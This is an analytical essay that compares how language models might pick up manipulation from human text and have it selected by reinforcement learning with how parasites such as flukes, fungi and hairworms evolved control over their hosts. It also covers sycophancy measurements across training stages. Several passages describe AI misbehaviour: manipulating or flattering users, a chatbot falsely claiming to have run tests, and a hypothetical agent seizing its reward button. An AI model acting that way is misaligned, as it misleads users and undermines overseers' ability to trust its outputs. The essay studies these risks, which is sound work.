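# Manipulation inherited from human text and manipulation evolved from scratch: language models compared with parasites

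## The claim that reinforcement learning only has to select

Some parasites change their hosts' behaviour in ways that help the parasite survive or spread, which biologists call host manipulation. The lancet liver fluke is the textbook example. Ants that carry its larvae climb blades of grass and clamp on, which puts them where a grazing sheep will swallow them. On the usual account, this effect evolved slowly in the fluke's ancestors, as small inherited changes arose at random and those that got more larvae into sheep became common.

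Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also influence the people who use them, and parts of their training can reward them for it. But before any rewards are involved, developers train such a model to predict a huge body of human writing, which includes sales letters, sermons, propaganda, phishing emails and advice columns about domineering husbands. This writing contains millions of attempts by one person to influence another, often with some record of whether the attempt worked. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which rewards shape behaviour, may therefore only have to select a manipulative tactic (a recognisable way of influencing someone, such as flattery or a false claim of authority) that the model can already produce, rather than slowly invent one.

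If this "head-start claim" is right, a badly chosen reward could bring out manipulation quickly, and tests of a model before reinforcement learning would show much of what to expect afterwards. Otherwise, manipulation has to emerge from a longer search, and those tests would miss it.

### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, a computer draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the probabilities.

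Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers take web pages, books and other writing, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make each actual next token a little more likely. The resulting base model continues text in the same style, so if it is given the opening of a scam email, it writes more of the scam email. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model in the same way on a far smaller set of example responses, mostly of an assistant answering requests, and the model learns to imitate them. In preference optimisation, a person or another model marks which of two responses is better, and training makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Some versions first build a separate "reward model" that predicts these judgements.

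In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs instead of imitating a supplied text. A person or a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs in each situation. A rollout is one complete output or conversation sampled from the policy, and the reward is its score. The RL and preference optimisation stages overlap somewhat, since reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does preference optimisation by running RL against a reward model.

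The most important feature of this set-up is that an RL update can only work on what the policy samples. In pretraining and SFT, the examples come from outside, so a model can learn something it would never have written. In RL, a manipulative tactic that never appears in a rollout earns no reward, however effective it would be, and training can strengthen it only indirectly, by strengthening something else that leads towards it.

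### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means influencing what someone believes or does by means they can recognise as an attempt to influence them, such as an argument or an open appeal. Manipulation works largely because the person does not recognise the attempt, or cannot weigh it as they would weigh a reason. Deception causes a false belief that helps bring about some further result, such as a higher score. Manipulation and deception overlap, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking by dwelling on how rarely her friends call may be manipulating her, even if what it says is true. A chatbot that reports passing tests it never ran is deceiving its user, but it relies only on ordinary trust.

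Philosophers have not settled whether a language model can intend to manipulate, but the argument here does not depend on the answer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. The paper's example is a recommender, software that picks what a user sees next, trained to maximise engagement. It could score well by steering people into a long video series, because people who have put hours into something tend to continue with it. The formal definition uses a causal diagram that runs from the system's decisions to its reward. If a path in the diagram passes through the user's state of mind, the system can earn reward by changing that state of mind.

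They use a minimal notion of intent. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status. Even this notion is hard to test, because the definitions they review require access to a system's utility function and its model of the world, and nobody can simply look these up in a language model. An earlier definition of manipulation by language agents, from Kenton and colleagues, leaves out intent.

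Effects and incentives are easier to study than intentions. Researchers can test whether using a system gives people beliefs they would not otherwise hold, and whether reward rises when it does. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Emmons explains a mathematical definition of "deceptive inflation" that takes this approach. It concerns a person's belief about how much reward the system's behaviour earned, and it compares the policy in question with a reference policy. The comparison makes the claim causal (this policy, relative to the reference, produced the inflated belief) and sets a baseline, since people misjudge things to some degree whatever the system does. Biologists studying the fluke similarly ask what the infection does to the ant and whether natural selection favoured it for that effect, without considering the fluke's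 intentions.

Attributing manipulation this way requires choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's earlier state is a poor one, because people also change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system tried to change their minds can prompt them to say yes. Harm is best kept out of the definition. For example, a form that makes organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia, which seems manipulative on some accounts even though most would consider it a public benefit.

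### The argument in four premises

The head-start claim rests on an argument that its supporters seldom write out in full. It runs as follows.

1. Parasites evolved their control over hosts de novo, that is, by slow incremental variation and without a working version taken from elsewhere.
2. A pretrained language model already holds the manipulative tactics that humans use.
3. RL strengthens whatever rewarded behaviour the model samples.
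4. The model samples the tactics it holds often enough for RL to strengthen them.

Therefore, where the reward favours manipulation, RL need only select a tactic and does not have to invent one.

Premises 2 to 4 are enough to support the conclusion about language models. Premise 1 supplies the contrast with parasites. If it is false, the conclusion about models still holds, but the difference between models and parasites shrinks. The conclusion also depends on the condition "where the reward favours manipulation". If a manipulative answer earns no more reward than an honest one, RL does not select for manipulation, however large the model's repertoire.

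### Where the claim came from

An early version of this claim appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk. The researcher Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked what exactly goes wrong if you "reward the agent when it makes you smile". In his scenario, a human watches a capable, pretrained agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its activities make the human smile. The traditional fear is that the agent ends up seizing the button. A traditional objection is that an agent that has never seized the button has never been rewarded for doing so, and would first have to stumble on the idea.

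One reply in the thread addressed that doubt by arguing that pretrained models don't need exploration to learn that pressing the button gets more reward than doing what the humans want, because GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) would already give that answer if asked. The only exploration left, the reply argued, is for the model to earn reward once after drawing an analogy between its present situation and the many texts about AI and reward.

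The thread also contains a natural objection, which is that knowing the button yields reward is a prediction about the world, not a motive to press it. People know about the reward centres in their own brains and mostly care about other things. A reply described how the model could learn to press the button without wanting reward. From its surroundings, the model infers that this is fairly probably the "make humans smile" task familiar from its training text. It predicts that an agent in such a text would go for the button, and outputs that action. The action scores well, so the update reinforces it. Another comment came even closer to the head-start claim, suggesting that RL on top of a text predictor might mostly select which humans the model imitates and teach it little that is specific to the task.

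No experiment accompanied this claim, which was about pressing reward buttons rather than flattery. It extends easily to flattery, though, because human writing contains far more flattery than discussion of reward buttons.

In an academic paper the following year, Carroll and colleagues listed two separate ways a system can learn manipulation. It can imitate manipulative human data, or it can be optimised for human approval, clicks or watch time. The head-start claim combines the two, with imitation supplying manipulative behaviours and optimisation selecting among them.

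A later forum essay, *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, describes a model that is trained on the words of rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice and ends up with something like three separate predictors, one for each. On this "persona" view, a manipulator is one more character the model can write, and RL could make that character appear more often without having to create it.

### What each premise needs

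Premise 1 holds only if the parasite's effect on its host evolved through selection for transmission, rather than being a side effect of illness. The parasite's lineage must also have evolved the effect from scratch. A parasite that took over a response already present in its host, or acquired a useful gene from another organism, would have had a head start of its own.

Premise 2 depends on what "holds" means. A model that can define a guilt trip, or write one for a character in a novel, may still never use one on a user who is about to end a conversation. *Reward button alignment*, an essay on training an AI to want its reward button pressed, gives the example that people become addicted to drugs by trying them, not by learning that they exist. In RL on a language model, likewise, a description that stays in the model's parameters earns no reward. But the button-pressing story shows how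 a description can lead a model to try the behavior, since a text predictor tends to act out what its texts describe. The premise therefore needs evidence about what models produce in the relevant situations when no one asks for manipulation. SFT may have made such unrequested manipulation much rarer than it was in the base model.

Premise 3 is the safest of the four, provided it is stated without attributing motives to the model. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* examines the assumptions behind a popular account in which humans can be fooled into giving reward and models exploit this to get more of it. That account assumes that the model seeks reward. In TurnTrout's *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward instead triggers an update that makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. If users approve of rollouts that contain flattery, this process makes flattery more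 common, whether or not the model seeks reward. That is enough to support premise 3, provided that the tactic scores higher than the honest alternatives and that the update reinforces the tactic rather than something else in the rollout.

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to maximise a model's payoff against a cooperating opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. The model learned to defect. It also became more selfish on tasks outside the training, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another who has no say. Jiao and colleagues suggest that narrow RL can shift latent social preferences. This fits selection among dispositions the model already had, but a new disposition that spread beyond the game would produce the same before-and-after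 scores. The game also made the search easy, because a policy with only two moves to choose from will normally try defection early.

The argument depends most on premise 4, because most ways of influencing a person take more than one move. A tactic has to turn up often enough for the training run at hand to reinforce it. Carroll and colleagues observe that even a randomly initialised system could behave in maximally manipulative ways, with extremely low probability, but nobody would credit such a system with a head start. A tactic that turns up once in a thousand rollouts will appear about a hundred times in a run of a hundred thousand, while one that turns up once in ten billion will almost certainly not appear. Even a tactic that does appear may not be the one reinforced. In the small simulated policies of *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, whichever high-reward action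 starts out likelier comes to dominate, so a rare manipulative answer can lose to a common honest one that users like nearly as well. Tactics that take many moves are harder still to reinforce. A compliment fits into one sentence, but a system cannot make someone dependent on it in a single step, and a slow campaign is rewarded only if the policy samples many of its moves in one conversation or over several.

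The conclusion that RL only has to select leaves open whether it could do more. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a position paper about reasoning, grants that training on human examples biases exploration in a helpful direction, but argues that the same bias may hold a model back. It cites the board game Go, where AlphaGo learned from human games before improving through RL. AlphaZero started from random play, saw no human games, and surpassed AlphaGo with more creative strategies. So a search from scratch can outperform one that starts from human examples, at least in Go, where a program can play itself any number of times and the rules determine who won. There is no comparable simulator of human reactions. The usual substitute is a second language model that plays the user, and that model learned what people are like from the same human text.

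## How parasites acquired control over their hosts

Premise 1 of the head-start argument is that parasites evolved their control over hosts from scratch. There is detailed evidence that selection favoured this control in a few species, but only circumstantial evidence in most. The claim that the control evolved from scratch is harder to defend, because many parasites trigger behaviour that their hosts already had, and one group of worms may have taken hundreds of genes from the insects it controls.

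### Telling manipulation from illness

Infection alters the behaviour of almost any animal. A parasite uses up the host's reserves, damages tissue and provokes the immune system, which may make the host slow, restless or careless. If the parasite matures in birds and a bird catches the slowed host, the illness has helped the parasite spread. Biologists still count the slowness as a by-product of infection unless natural selection favoured parasites that caused it because it helped them spread.

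Odd behaviour may also be the host's own defence. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (de Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) describes beetle larvae that brush and rub attacking roundworms off their bodies, termites that groom fungal spores off their nestmates, and ants that build antibacterial resin into their nests. Some of these behaviours protect relatives rather than the insect that performs them. So even an act that kills an infected insect could, in principle, have evolved because it benefited the insect's kin.

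Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, list five steps that a full account of manipulation would connect:

1. The parasite establishes itself in the host.
2. A gland or other structure in the parasite releases a substance, which they call a manipulation factor.
3. The substance acts on the host's physiology.
4. The host's internal chemistry changes, for example in its brain.
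5. The host's behaviour changes in a way that raises the parasite's fitness.

Most research covers steps 1, 4 and 5, but not steps 2 and 3. Rats infected with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that cats spread in their faeces, make more testosterone. They then lose some of the chemical marks on the DNA in their amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, and stop avoiding the smell of cat urine. Mice infected with *Leishmania amazonensis* have altered levels of immune signalling molecules in the front of the brain a few months later, and behave anxiously. When larvae of the wasp *Cotesia congregata* leave the caterpillar they grew up in, the caterpillar clears octopamine, an insect neurotransmitter, from its blood much more slowly, which may be why it stops feeding. Herbison and colleagues could not point to a substance from the parasite that starts the process in any of these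 cases. The host's immune system, or its body's attempts to restore a normal balance, might produce the same changes.

They compare this with tobacco. Someone who had never heard of nicotine could observe that smokers have more dopamine in their brains, but not say what in the smoke was responsible. The jewel wasp's equivalent of nicotine is known. The wasp injects venom from a gland directly into a cockroach's brain, where a toxin in the venom sharply reduces the firing of neurons that use octopamine. The cockroach no longer walks on its own initiative, and the wasp leads it to a burrow.

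Finding a substance from the parasite that changes the host's behaviour would show that the parasite causes the change, but not that selection favoured the substance for that effect. When a wasp injects venom into the brain of an insect it needs alive, it is hard to think of another use for the venom. But a worm's secretion that changes its host's behaviour might have evolved because it protects the worm from immune attack.

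Researchers can also test the rival explanations directly. Hairworms grow inside insects and have to reach water to mate, and their hosts jump in. One proposal was that the worm makes its host thirsty, or mimics thirst. *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* (Coates, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared infected house crickets with crickets deprived of water. In a Y-shaped maze, neither group chose the arm with water more often than chance. Once they reached the edge of the trough, both groups were more likely than controls to interact with the water. The thirsty crickets held their heads under but were no more likely than controls to get in, while every infected cricket that interacted with the water went right in. Infection altered the levels of 27 blood proteins, and dehydration altered 17 different ones. So thirst probably does not drive these crickets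 into the water, but the experiment does not show what does.

### What the worm studies show

The timing of a change in behaviour can also help distinguish manipulation from illness. Many parasitic worms reach their next host when it eats the current one, but a young worm that cannot yet survive in the next host dies if the current one is eaten. If selection shaped the effect on behaviour, hosts should become easier prey only once the worm can survive the move.

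Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, tested this with a meta-analysis of 207 studies of helminths (parasitic worms such as tapeworms and flukes), covering 1,635 observations from 82 parasite and 80 host taxa. She expresses each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between infected and uninfected animals in standard deviations. Positive values mean that infection probably makes the host easier to catch.

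| Condition | Estimated effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All parasites | 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.82 |
| Mature parasites | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| Immature parasites | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 |
| Mature and immature together | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 |
| Suitable predator, or a general predator cue, present | 0.63 | 0.25 to 0.99 |
| No predator present | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.66 |

Selection for transmission should produce the contrast seen between mature and immature worms. Most of the observations are of behaviour used as a proxy for predation risk, such as activity or habitat choice, but the result also holds where researchers measured susceptibility to predators directly. For mature worms, the estimate from these direct measurements is 1.04, with a wide interval of 0.31 to 1.82, based on 65 observations in 32 papers.

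These figures may include by-products of infection, however, because a mature worm is usually bigger than an immature one and may simply make its host sicker. Biologists disagree about which changes count as manipulation, so Hafer-Hahmann did not try to exclude by-products and included any change in behaviour that could plausibly increase transmission. Theory also predicts that immature worms should make their hosts more cautious. On average they did not, although they do in some well-studied species.

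Two features of the data suggest that the published effects are too large. Less precise studies of mature worms reported much stronger effects, which suggests that journals and authors favour striking results, and the analysis includes a term to account for this. Effects were also weaker when researchers infected the hosts themselves, at 0.47 for mature worms against 0.85 in animals infected in the wild. Adding this factor did not clearly improve the statistical model, but such a gap could easily arise, because a bold animal that feeds in risky places may pick up more parasites and then look manipulated even if the worms had no effect on it.

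The meta-analysis also bears on how often manipulation evolved. Related worms that inherited it from a common ancestor should affect their hosts to a similar degree, but the parasites' family tree accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in the full dataset. The hosts' family tree accounted for 2.8%. Hafer-Hahmann considers this consistent with many independent origins, but it is weak evidence by itself because 84% of the variation was unexplained and may have hidden similarities among related worms. If manipulation did evolve many times, its starting materials are probably common, which fits poorly with the idea that each parasite builds a complicated mechanism from nothing.

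### Routes to manipulation

Biologists have proposed several routes by which selection could arrive at manipulation. They overlap, and a single parasite may have followed more than one.

Manipulation can begin as a side effect, when a parasite harms its host in a way that happens to aid transmission. Parasites vary in how strongly they produce the effect, and their offspring inherit some of that variation. Parasites whose version aids transmission more leave more offspring, so the effect becomes stronger, more precise or better timed over generations.

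*Mechanisms behind the Madness* (De Bekker, Beckerson and Elya, 2021) reviews how fungi change the behaviour of insects they infect, and its examples show the kind of physical effects that control might have evolved from. Species of *Ophiocordyceps* make ants climb a plant and bite into it before they die, which holds the corpse in place while the fungus grows a stalk and releases spores. The fungus grows between the muscle fibres of the ant's jaws until it makes up about 40% of the mass there. The fibres separate and their contracting units shorten, which may help to lock the jaws. In flies infected with *Entomophthora muscae*, the wings rise over about 15 minutes, probably because of pressure on the muscles of the thorax, and this clears a path for the spores.

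A fungus that grows in muscle does so to feed, so effects like these could have begun as accidents. But damage alone does not explain the finished behaviour, because the common insect fungi *Beauveria* and *Metarhizium* also destroy tissue in living hosts without producing anything so precise. The parasite's position also seems to matter. In ants infected by flukes, the parasite's location relative to the ant's nervous tissue determines whether the ant bites as well as climbs.

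Parasites can evolve to exploit responses their hosts already have. In animals, certain internal states trigger particular behaviours. Thirst sends them towards water, and an immune reaction can put them off food. An infection may incidentally produce one of these states. If the resulting behaviour benefits the parasite, selection favours parasites that produce the state more strongly or at a better time. The parasite does not have to evolve control over the host's movements, because the host supplies the whole behaviour. The host cannot easily lose the response, because it needs to respond this way when it really is thirsty or ill.

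Thirst may work this way in a small crustacean, the sandhopper *Talorchestia quoyana*. *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects* (Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a roundworm that makes the sandhopper's blood more concentrated. The host burrows down to saturated sand, where the worm needs to emerge. The same explanation failed for hairworms and crickets, so similar behaviour in two hosts need not have the same cause. The caterpillars that stop eating when wasp larvae emerge are another candidate, because the species also eats less after an immune challenge.

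**Interfering with chemical signals.** Parasites already release many substances to digest tissue or evade the immune system. Some may affect the host's nerves or hormones by chance. If one of them changes the host's behaviour in a way that helps the parasite, selection can increase its production or limit it to the stage of the parasite's life when it helps. Herbison and colleagues note that a parasite may adapt an existing tissue for this purpose instead of evolving a new gland.

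*Entomophthora* and its relatives grow into their hosts' brains, where a secretion could act directly on neurons. *Ophiocordyceps* stays out of the ant's nervous tissue until the ant is dead, so if it controls the ant chemically, it does so from outside the brain. De Bekker, Beckerson and Elya say that nobody has yet proved any of the mechanisms proposed for these fungi.

On all of these routes, even the earliest version of the manipulation helps the parasite a little, though refining it takes longer. The early benefit matters because selection cannot preserve a step for a benefit that comes only later.

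### Behaviour the host already has

Viruses that infect caterpillars are the clearest example of parasites using behaviour their hosts already have. A caterpillar infected with a baculovirus becomes unusually active, climbs high on its food plant, dies there and liquefies. Virus particles then drop onto leaves that other caterpillars eat. *Gene expression during zombie ant biting behavior* (De Bekker, Ohm and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments that traced parts of this sequence to two viral genes.

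The gene *ptp* encodes an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from proteins, which is one of the ways cells ordinarily turn signals up or down. In an infected caterpillar, it causes a bout of intense movement like those healthy caterpillars have when they search for a place to pupate. The gene *egt* encodes an enzyme that acts on the hormones that control moulting. Healthy caterpillars climb at night to feed and come down by day, when predators are about. When the virus expresses *egt*, the caterpillar climbs but does not come back down.

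The caterpillar already has the leg movements and the daily routine, and the virus affects when they start and stop, so neither gene needs to contain a plan for wandering or climbing. A small genetic change can therefore have a large and well-organised effect. This reuse of an existing trait or response for a new function is called co-option. The evidence for it here is good but incomplete. Researchers do not know which pathways in the caterpillar the two enzymes act on, though the attraction of infected caterpillars to light suggests that light perception is involved. The 2021 fungus review also describes the genes more cautiously, as apparently involved in one strain of the virus.

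It is plausible that the virus got the genes themselves from insects, since insects make enzymes of both general kinds and viruses do pick up genes from their hosts. The experiments on caterpillar behaviour show what *ptp* and *egt* do now, but they cannot establish where the genes came from. That would require comparing their sequences with those of insects and other viruses. The argument for co-option does not depend on the genes' origin, because the behaviour belongs to the caterpillar in either case.

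The ant fungus fits premise 1 better. Carpenter ants don't normally bite a plant and hold on until they die. De Bekker and colleagues injected ants with *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, waited for them to bite, and measured gene activity in their heads during the bite and again about four hours later, when the ants appeared dead. They also sequenced the fungus's genome, which has about 7,800 genes. During the bite, 1,417 of these genes were more active than in fungus grown in a dish. Most of these 1,417 had no counterpart in the 16 other fungi they examined.

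The unique genes may have evolved from scratch to produce a new behaviour, but "unique" here means only that the comparison found no recognisable relative. A unique gene could have evolved from an old one and changed beyond recognition, or it could have relatives in fungi that nobody has sequenced. The fungus also has 34 genes that resemble bacterial toxin genes, at least twice as many as any of the others in the comparison, but the resemblance doesn't establish where they came from. The ant contributes to the behaviour too, because it could already climb and bite. The fungus makes it combine these actions at a particular time and keeps it from letting go.

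### The hairworm's mantid-like genes

Hairworms of the genus *Chordodes* are the most direct challenge to the idea that parasites evolved manipulation from scratch. They hatch in water and enter aquatic insects such as mayflies, which carry them to land. A praying mantis eats the insect, and the worm grows inside the mantis. When the worm matures, the mantis jumps into water and the worm escapes to breed.

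*Stolen genes allow parasitic control of behavior* (2023), an announcement from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes how a team led by Tappei Mishina compared gene activity in parasitic worms and their mantid hosts before, during and after manipulation. In the worms, more than 3,000 genes became more active during manipulation and about 1,500 became less active. In the mantids' brains, gene activity did not change, and the team could not distinguish it from that of uninfected mantids. They concluded that the worm makes its own proteins to act on the mantid's nervous system, rather than causing the mantid's brain to make different ones.

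Many of the 4,500 changes may have nothing to do with the mantid, because a worm that is about to leave its host is also maturing and preparing for life in water. The mantid's brain may also have been affected even though its gene activity didn't change, since a protein can alter how neurons fire without affecting which genes they use.

The team searched a database for the origins of the worm's genes and found that more than 1,400 of them closely matched mantid genes. In hairworms that do not live in mantids, the same genes were missing or very different. If *Chordodes* had inherited them from its own ancestors, they should have looked most like the genes of other hairworms. The team inferred horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between organisms other than from parent to offspring, and thought that it had happened many times, from several mantid species. The matching genes include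 some associated with daily rhythms, the regulation of nerve signals, and attraction to light, which could lead a mantid to a pool that reflects light.

If this is right, the worm acquired molecules that mantids had already evolved for their own use, so it did not have to discover by trial and error which molecules affect a mantid.

Other biologists were impressed but wanted more evidence. In Scientific American's *How a Parasitic Worm Forces Praying Mantises to Drown Themselves*, Etienne Danchin pointed out that the team had found the sequences in worm tissue but had not located them in the worm's genome, so some could be contamination from the mantid. Julie Dunning Hotopp advised waiting for a whole genome before judging. The worry is reasonable because the worm grows inside a mantid. Contamination could even look like a change in gene activity if worms carried more of it at one stage than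 at another. But it would not explain as well why the matches seemed to come from several mantid species, since every worm in the study had come from the same one.

The hairworm claim is similar in scale to an earlier one that proved wrong. *Discovery of a bacteriophage sequence in a mite genome assembly* reports that the first genome of a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, was published in 2015 with the claim that one-sixth of its genes had arrived by horizontal transfer, mostly from bacteria. Other groups soon showed that these genes were contamination. *Rampant loss of universal metazoan genes revealed by a chromosome-level genome assembly* reports 11,114 genes in one hairworm species and 8,717 in another. If *Chordodes* has a similar total, 1,400 transferred genes would be between an eighth and a sixth of its genes.

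DNA does seem to move between parasitic worms and their hosts, but the known transfers are much smaller. *Horizontal transfer of a retrotransposon between parasitic nematodes and the common shrew* reports a search of 81 roundworm genomes and 98 mammal genomes for one kind of mobile DNA, which can copy itself from place to place in a genome. The search found one element shared by a shrew and nine roundworm species, and another shared by cattle, sheep and two roundworm species. The paper concludes that such transfers are not common. Ordinary genes cannot copy themselves in this way, so they may move even less often.

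*Horse Y chromosome assembly displays unique evolutionary features* reports a sequence shared by horses and a roundworm that lives in them, and shows how to check properly whether the worms inherit it. The researchers collected worm eggs, larvae and adults, dissected the adults' gonads, body wall and intestine, and tested the samples for sequences found only in horses, only in the worm, and in both. A worm's intestine may well contain horse DNA, so finding the shared sequence there would not show that worms inherit it. An inherited sequence should also be present in eggs and gonads, without other horse DNA.

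No comparable result has yet appeared for *Chordodes*, but a reanalysis has found a different problem with the original data. De Vivo (2026), in *Open Data and Bioinformatics Reveal Species Misidentification in Chordodes (Phylum Nematomorpha)*, extracted a gene that biologists use as a species barcode from the 19 worms in Mishina's dataset, all of which the team had labelled *Chordodes fukuii*. Eight matched or nearly matched *C. formosanus*, and eleven matched or nearly matched *C. japonensis*. Wider genetic comparisons also pointed to two species, with a few worms of possibly mixed ancestry. De Vivo argues that the original results still hold because the worms still grouped by stage of infection. This is a good defence of the finding about gene activity, but it has little bearing on where the mantid-like genes came from.

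De Vivo calls for a *Chordodes* reference genome. When he last checked the public database GenBank, in late June 2026, it held 13 hairworm genomes from eight species, up from none before 2023. *Comparative genomics of parasitoid lifestyle as exemplified by Mermithidae and Nematomorpha* (Kirangwa, Bednarski and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, covers four hairworm species and three mermithids, roundworms with a similar way of life, but no *Chordodes*. It therefore cannot test the claim that the transferred genes are absent or very different in hairworms that do not live in mantids, which requires a genome from a species that does.

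The mantid result also doesn't seem to hold for water-seeking in general. Bhattarai and colleagues studied earwigs that enter water when infected with a mermithid roundworm. They sequenced three or four animals at each stage and mapped the results to draft genomes of both species, which makes it easier to tell host genes from parasite genes. Here the host's gene activity did change, with only six earwig genes differing between early and late infection but 233 between late infection and manipulation. The activity of the roundworm's genes changed too, including many involved in moving substances across membranes. Nobody has yet tested whether altering any of these candidate genes alters the behaviour, but the results suggest that two groups of worms evolved different ways of making their hosts enter water.

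### Where a manipulative trait can come from

The material for a manipulative trait can come from at least four sources, and one trait may draw on several of them.

- **New mutation** changes the parasite's own DNA and produces something its lineage did not have. The ant fungus's unique genes are the likeliest example here. This is the source that premise 1 has in mind, and the parasite has to wait for the right change to occur.
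- **Existing variation** consists of heritable differences already present among the parasites. When conditions change, selection can act on them at once. Hafer-Hahmann notes that host manipulation responds rapidly to selection in experiments, which is hard to explain unless the variation was there at the start.
- **Co-option** puts an existing trait to a new use. The trait may belong to the host, like the caterpillar's climbing, or to the parasite, like a tissue that already secretes something else.
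- **Transfer** brings in a gene that evolved in another organism. It need not end the process. Wanjek (2026), in *Parasitic Plants Steal and 'Genetically Engineer' Foreign Genes for Their Own Gain*, reports on Japanese research in which a gene that a parasitic plant had taken from its host went on changing in structure while keeping its original function.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. Parasites probably refined their control over many generations, but they often began with something that already worked, usually a host behaviour and perhaps sometimes a gene. The difference between parasites and language models is one of degree.

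Training on human text most resembles gene transfer. According to Mishina, the worm's proteins affect mantids because mantids evolved them. A language model similarly learns flattery, guilt trips and false urgency from the species it will talk to. These tactics also depend on co-option, since flattery works only on someone who already likes praise. Later reinforcement learning looks more like selection on existing variation.

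Pretraining gives a language model a larger head start than gene transfer gives any worm. The genes that *Chordodes* may have acquired had routine functions in mantids and became a means of control only in the worm, whereas a phishing email was written to influence people. Horizontal transfer is also accidental and usually moves few genes at a time, and a gene that doesn't benefit its recipient tends to decay. Pretraining is deliberate and covers a vast amount of text of every kind, whether or not it helps the model influence people.

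In other ways, the comparison overstates what the model acquires. A transferred gene is a distinct stretch of DNA that can go on producing much the same protein in the organism that receives it. Pretraining adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything it writes, rather than adding each tactic as a separate part. The model may end up with a clumsy version of a tactic, or one that appears only when it writes fiction. The training text also contains fraud warnings and complaints about manipulative husbands, so the model learns objections to the tactics as well as the tactics.

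In a population of worms, selection can eliminate one variant without changing the others, because each variant is carried by separate individuals. A language model's tactics all share one set of parameters, so training that strengthens one tactic can also change the rest. This may be why the model that Jiao and colleagues trained to defect in one game became more selfish in others.

A gene has no effect unless cells use it. The hairworm case is persuasive partly because the mantid-like genes were often more active during manipulation, when the worm would need them. Likewise, a tactic that a model has learned has no effect on anyone unless the model uses it.

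## What a model holds before reinforcement learning

Premise 2 of the head-start argument is that a pretrained language model already holds the manipulative tactics that humans use. "Holds" could mean three things. The model may be able to describe a tactic, such as by explaining what a guilt trip is. It may be able to perform the tactic on request, such as by writing a guilt-tripping text message for a character in a story. Or it may use the tactic unasked on the person it is talking to. The probability that it does so in a given situation is its spontaneous rate. Reinforcement learning (RL) acts directly only on this unasked use, because it trains the model on its own samples.

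Other processes had already found any manipulation tactics that a model holds before reinforcement learning. Humans evolved to care about praise, status and being left out. Over thousands of years, people found ways to exploit this, copied the ones that worked and wrote many of them down.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-measured case of influence that nobody requested. Researchers can state a wrong answer and count how often a model adopts it. Sycophancy is also among the mildest tactics and takes only a sentence, so a high rate is weak evidence of how often a model uses more elaborate ones.

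### An early disagreement

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only later models with instruction training clearly agreed with the user.

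This dispute was still going in 2026, when Yao, Parihar and colleagues described it in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. One group had reported that small base models abandon their answers about half the time when a user merely objects, while another had concluded that base models "barely cave". Yao and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the usual measure, the share of answers that change, which mixes how strongly a suggestion influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Researchers had also used this measure for two different situations, one in which a question arrives with someone's claim attached and another in which the user objects after the model has answered.

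### Gap, push and flip

To separate influence from firmness, Yao and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They read the probability of each option directly from the model and defined three quantities:

- The **gap** is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer, minus that of the suggested option. It measures how firmly the model holds its answer against that option.
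- The **push** is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap.
- A **flip** occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and option B 12%. The correct answer is five times as likely, so the gap is ln 5, or about 1.6. If "I think the answer is B" has a push of 2, it divides that ratio by e², or about 7.4. Option B is now about one and a half times as likely as the correct answer, so the model changes its answer to B. If further training makes the correct answer a hundred times as likely as B, the gap is about 4.6. The same push then leaves the correct answer more than thirteen times as likely, and the model keeps it. Someone who only counted changed answers would conclude that training had made the model resistant, even though the sentence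 reduced the gap by 2 both times.

Yao and colleagues found something similar in real models. They tested 13 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) from five lineages, each running from a base model to a released one. Post-training (all training after pretraining) increased the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of two to twenty. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The released models flipped less often than their base models mainly because their leads were larger, since the suggestion's pull did not weaken.

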